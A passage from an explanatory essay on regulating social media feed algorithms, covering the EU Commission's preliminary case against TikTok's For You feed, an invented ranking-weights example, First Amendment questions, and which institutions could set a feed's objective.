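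On 6 November 2026 the European Commission reached its preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health. The Commission believes TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

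According to SCL, the changes the Commission has in mind are for TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. The Commission would limit the objective by ruling out one proxy and favouring another, but it would not write the formula.

Here is an invented example of how the changes could work. A girl has pressed "Not Interested" on diet videos but sometimes still watches them. The system can show her either a diet video or a cooking video.

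| | Diet video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chance of pressing "Not Interested" | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Score with 0.1 per second, 1 for a like and −5 for "Not Interested" | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Score with −10 for "Not Interested" | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Score with the original weights but no viewing time | −1.4 | 0.1 |

Under the original weights, the diet video goes first. Either doubling the penalty for "Not Interested" or dropping viewing time would put the cooking video first. But even with the doubled penalty, the diet video would score 2.1 and go first again if it were absorbing enough for the girl to watch for 50 seconds instead of 40. If viewing time were dropped, those extra seconds would not affect the score.

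The Commission would still have to define "signal". TikTok might drop viewing time from the score but keep using records of past viewing to predict likes. If the girl tends to like the kinds of videos she watches for longest, those predictions could bring the diet videos back. TikTok could also replace viewing time with a similar measure, such as whether people finish a video or watch it twice. And if managers kept judging new versions of the algorithm by minutes of use, they would probably pick whichever version recovered the lost minutes. A rule on the weights would therefore need a second rule on the tests used to decide which version to launch.

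A feed ranked without data on viewing time would also serve some users worse. Many people scroll without pressing anything, and the time they spend on each video is the best evidence of what interests them. They would see more generic recommendations unless TikTok persuaded them to state their preferences.

TikTok denies the Commission's findings. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) quotes a company representative calling several of the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok says it already gives users direct control over what they see.

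Dittmer, whose article draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok, welcomes the case but finds enforcement too slow. Under the Digital Services Act, companies write their own risk assessments, and regulators have to prove that the assessments fall short of standards the law leaves unclear. She wants binding rules that require companies to prove their designs are safe, base feeds on users' stated preferences, and remove infinite scroll and autoplay. In July 2026 the Commission also objected to infinite scroll and autoplay on Meta's platforms, features the New Mexico judge refused to restrict.

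Binding rules would be quicker to enforce, but they could also lock in a mistake. In 2011, a regulator worried about misleading titles might well have required YouTube to rank by watch time, which the company later found too crude. Rules about results, such as a limit on how often a topic can return after a user rejects it, would stay useful for longer and leave companies free to find better proxies.

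### Whether a ranking rule restricts speech

Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school and a First Amendment expert, thinks Kaley's case should never have reached a jury, because all media try to keep people coming back. A novelist who ends each chapter on a cliffhanger does the same. The design of a feed may also be hard to separate from its content. An endless feed would keep few teenagers awake if its posts didn't interest them, so a company that has to pay damages for a harmful feed has a reason to remove posts as well as change features. It might start with posts about eating disorders, including those by people describing how they recovered.

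Defenders of design liability reply that many features can cause harm whatever the posts contain. A notification can wake a child even if the message is harmless. The New Mexico judge relied on rulings that took this approach, including one in which Nevada's highest court allowed a claim that TikTok had failed to make a reasonably safe app. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a child advocacy group, adds that by asking a court to approve its settlement, Meta admitted that states can regulate its design. This argument is weaker, because companies often agree to settlement terms that a legislature could not impose on them.

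Recommendations are harder to classify. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed some claims to proceed against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl, to whom its algorithm had promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video. The court called the algorithm TikTok's own expressive activity, which Section 230 does not protect. But this reasoning gives companies another defence, because the First Amendment may protect their own expression.

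In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court concluded that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own content standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed whose algorithm responds only to how users behave. A company may therefore weaken its claim to free-speech protection if it defends its feed as simply giving people what they click on. Its claim is stronger if it promotes civil or reliable posts, because its staff have then made a judgement about content.

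A ban on using viewing time would probably be easier to defend in an American court than an order to use a prosocial ranking, because a weight on viewing time applies equally to a sermon and a diet video. An order to favour civil posts would require the state to approve a definition of civility, and it is dangerous to let officials judge political argument.

Some states have already tried rules that do not refer to any viewpoint. In 2024 California and New York passed laws requiring parental consent before platforms show children feeds personalised from their data. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand for the time being, but blocked a provision that hid like counts from children by default. Eleven months later the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to hide like counts from children by default, treating them as one of the features least connected with content.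 The appeals court's ruling did not bind him, and Meta had itself proposed many of his measures.

The First Amendment leaves even less room to regulate political campaigns. American courts give political speech their strongest protection, so a law that stopped the Reyes campaign from training a truthful chatbot to persuade voters would very likely fail. The campaign and the company that supplies the model will go on choosing the chatbot's objective.

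### Knowledge, legitimacy and reach

An authority that sets an objective needs to understand the system, have a claim to choose for other people, and be able to bind enough companies for the choice to matter.

| | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Internal documents and sworn testimony, usually after the harm | They apply existing law and hear both sides | The companies in the case |
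| Attorneys general | The same documents, and audits under a settlement | Voters elect most of them, but they negotiate in private | Companies that settle, in the states that sign |
| European Commission | Can demand data and explanations from companies | Elected legislators gave it its powers, but its officials are unelected | Very large platforms across the EU |
| Legislatures | Mostly what others tell them | Voters can remove their members | Every company in the country, within the constitution |
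| Companies | The most, including experiments on their own users | Little claim to decide for people who don't use the service | Worldwide, but with a risk of losing users to rivals |
| Users | What they value, but little about how the feed works | A strong claim over their own feeds | Their own feeds only |

Companies know the most but have the weakest claim to decide for everyone else. Several of the 2026 measures are meant to give others access to that knowledge. The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to keep its research library available and let university oversight boards decide which researchers qualify. Under the settlement, an auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents and can require a plan to correct a serious weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, points out that the states will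 have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

Courts can also obtain information that a company would prefer to keep private, but they work slowly. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and received its order in August 2026. Meta improved its protections for teenagers during the case, so part of the order requires it to keep changes it had already made.

Legislatures have the strongest claim to choose between competing goals, and they can bind a whole industry, which the New Mexico judge could not do. He considered age checks essential, but federal children's privacy law restricts what Meta can collect from under-13s, even to find out their age. Only Congress, or the agency that writes the rules under that law, can change that. He noted that Britain, the European Union and Australia had all set limits on social media through their parliaments.

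Lawmakers find it easier to write a rule about who may use a platform than about what its feed should optimise. A ban for under-16s needs an age and a way to check it, while a ranking rule needs definitions of signals, tests and acceptable results, and people who can keep them up to date. This may help explain why most EU governments have, according to Dittmer, turned to banning teenagers from social media. A ban would leave the objective unchanged for everyone old enough to use the platform.

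The Digital Services Act already requires companies to reduce harm and lets them choose the formula, but it sets no measurable limits. Legislators could name the harms, perhaps with advice from a citizens' assembly, and a regulator could set the limits and inspect the data. Users could adjust their own feeds within those limits.

### The decisions still to come

Several pending decisions will show which of these powers survive a legal challenge. Meta and Google said they would appeal against the Los Angeles verdict. If an appeal court finds that Section 230 bars such claims about design, thousands of other lawsuits will become much weaker. If it upholds the verdict, companies will have more reason to consider expected damages when deciding what their feeds should optimise for.

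Meta also promised to appeal against the $375 million jury verdict in New Mexico. If it appeals against the August order too and posts a bond, the five-year period will pause until the courts decide. That appeal could test whether a judge may limit teenagers' hours and order like counts hidden. The courts would review the judge's refusal to order changes to the algorithms only if the state challenged it.

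Florida refused to join Meta's settlement and is still pursuing its own case, as are many individuals and school districts. If Florida wins, its judge may face the same question about algorithms that arose in New Mexico. Keller thinks the Meta and TikTok settlements may themselves lead to major First Amendment litigation. TikTok, YouTube and Snap also have to decide whether to accept Meta's terms, and their decisions will determine whether the stricter limits take effect.

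In Europe, TikTok can now respond to the Commission, which must also consult a board of national regulators before deciding. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would have to rule on whether the duty to reduce risks lets the Commission forbid a ranking signal. Dittmer also expects the proposed EU Kids Act and Digital Fairness Act to introduce new design rules.

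The US Congress may act as well. The Kids Online Safety Act had passed the House of Representatives and cleared a Senate committee by late August 2026, according to Common Dreams. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, oppose the bill because they think its risks to privacy outweigh its protections.

In 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is protected speech, and any American law about ranking would eventually raise that question. If such a feed is not protected, a state could ban viewing time as a signal, much as the Commission proposes. If it is, the state would have to convince a court that the harm justified the ban, using evidence that still consists mostly of surveys, internal documents and short experiments.
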